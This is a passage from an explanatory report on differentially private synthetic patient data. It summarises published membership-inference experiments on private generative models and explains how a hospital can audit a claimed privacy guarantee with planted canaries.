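The hospital should write down the guarantee's limits. The guarantee usually protects one record, so if the hospital trained with an epsilon of 1, a patient with five records is protected only at an epsilon of 5. The hospital can avoid this by clipping per patient instead of per record. Hafner and Sun warn that DP-SGD does not account for attackers with other data sets. That is too pessimistic about membership, since the inequality holds whatever else the attacker knows, but it is true of other inferences. If the synthetic file shows that a certain blood value usually goes with cancer, the insurer can apply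 that to anyone, including people the hospital has never treated.

### What tests of noise have found

The first experiments are mostly of historical interest. Hayes and colleagues trained a GAN for 500 epochs on images of the ten most photographed people, adding Gaussian noise inside the discriminator. The full-model attack did no better than guessing at an epsilon of 1.5 and reached 85% at 28.3. The images were very bad at epsilons below 10, so usable faces required a guarantee too weak to rule out an almost perfect attack.

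Chen and colleagues had the same difficulty with PGGAN. They could add only a little noise before the faces degraded, which left epsilon above 10 billion. The AUC of the attack that uses the weights still fell from 0.68 to 0.59, while that of the attack on samples alone barely changed, from 0.54 to 0.53. With 2,048 training faces, about the size of the hospital's data set, the AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.70 with the weights and from 0.79 to 0.68 with samples alone. A little noise and clipping discourage memorisation, as dropout does, but an epsilon this large adds no assurance. Training also took ten times as long, and Chen and colleagues left out their other models because the noise ruined the output.

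More recent tests differ on how close attackers come to the ceiling. Do and Alabi's attacks on a face diffusion model fell to chance even at an epsilon of 10. Annamalai and colleagues measured leakage from MST's internals at an epsilon of 3.10, which would let the insurer get up to 31% of its names right, but they measured no leakage from the output alone.

The VAE audit by Pierquin and colleagues gives some evidence that weak attacks do not fully explain such gaps. Their data had only eight possible records, so the attacker could come close to the best possible attack on samples, but the attacker's success still levelled off. They did not attack the weights of the same VAEs, so the experiment does not measure how much protection withholding the weights gave.

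Hafner and Sun see such gaps as a reason to consider a higher epsilon, since a realistic attacker learns less than the theory allows and the data would be better. This is reasonable for a file, provided the hospital reports that the file's protection now depends partly on the attacks it tried. It is a bad idea for a shared model, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the strongest attacks on them.

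Stadler and colleagues found that differentially private generators protected outliers only by making the synthetic data significantly less useful. The loss is greater for a hospital with 2,000 patients than for a national registry. The noise must be large enough to hide one patient's contribution however many others there are, so it makes up more of each update when there are fewer patients.

A hospital can generate synthetic discharge letters without training a model on patient data. *Phantoms and Disclosures* (2026) describes methods in which a model trained only on public text generates candidate records, and a differentially private vote based on the private records determines which ones to keep. After several rounds, the remaining records resemble the private ones. The model learns nothing about the patients, so sharing or losing it exposes none of them. The hospital still has to audit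 the letters, and the paper's proposed audit needs only the released data.

### Checking that the guarantee is real

A hospital that relies on a model's epsilon when sharing it also relies on the software being correct. Hafner and Sun list typical mistakes: code that clips the gradient of the whole batch instead of each person's, noise that is not properly random, and noise on the wrong scale when several machines share the work. Mistakes outside the training loop, such as reading the list of tumour types from the real data, also break the guarantee.

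An attack can reveal such mistakes. Suppose the software is meant to guarantee an epsilon of 1, and at some threshold the hospital's attack flags 120 of 2,000 members and 20 of 2,000 non-members, a ratio of 6. After allowing for chance with 95% confidence intervals, the true ratio is at least 3.2, which requires an epsilon of at least 1.2. This exceeds the guaranteed value, so the hospital should not release the model.

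An attack on ordinary patients' records may miss the fault, so auditors plant canaries and make them as conspicuous as possible. Hafner and Sun recommend a method by Nasr and colleagues, which they compare to an integration test. It needs only two training runs, and its results do not depend on the patient data. The hospital can run it before using any patient records and again whenever it updates the software.
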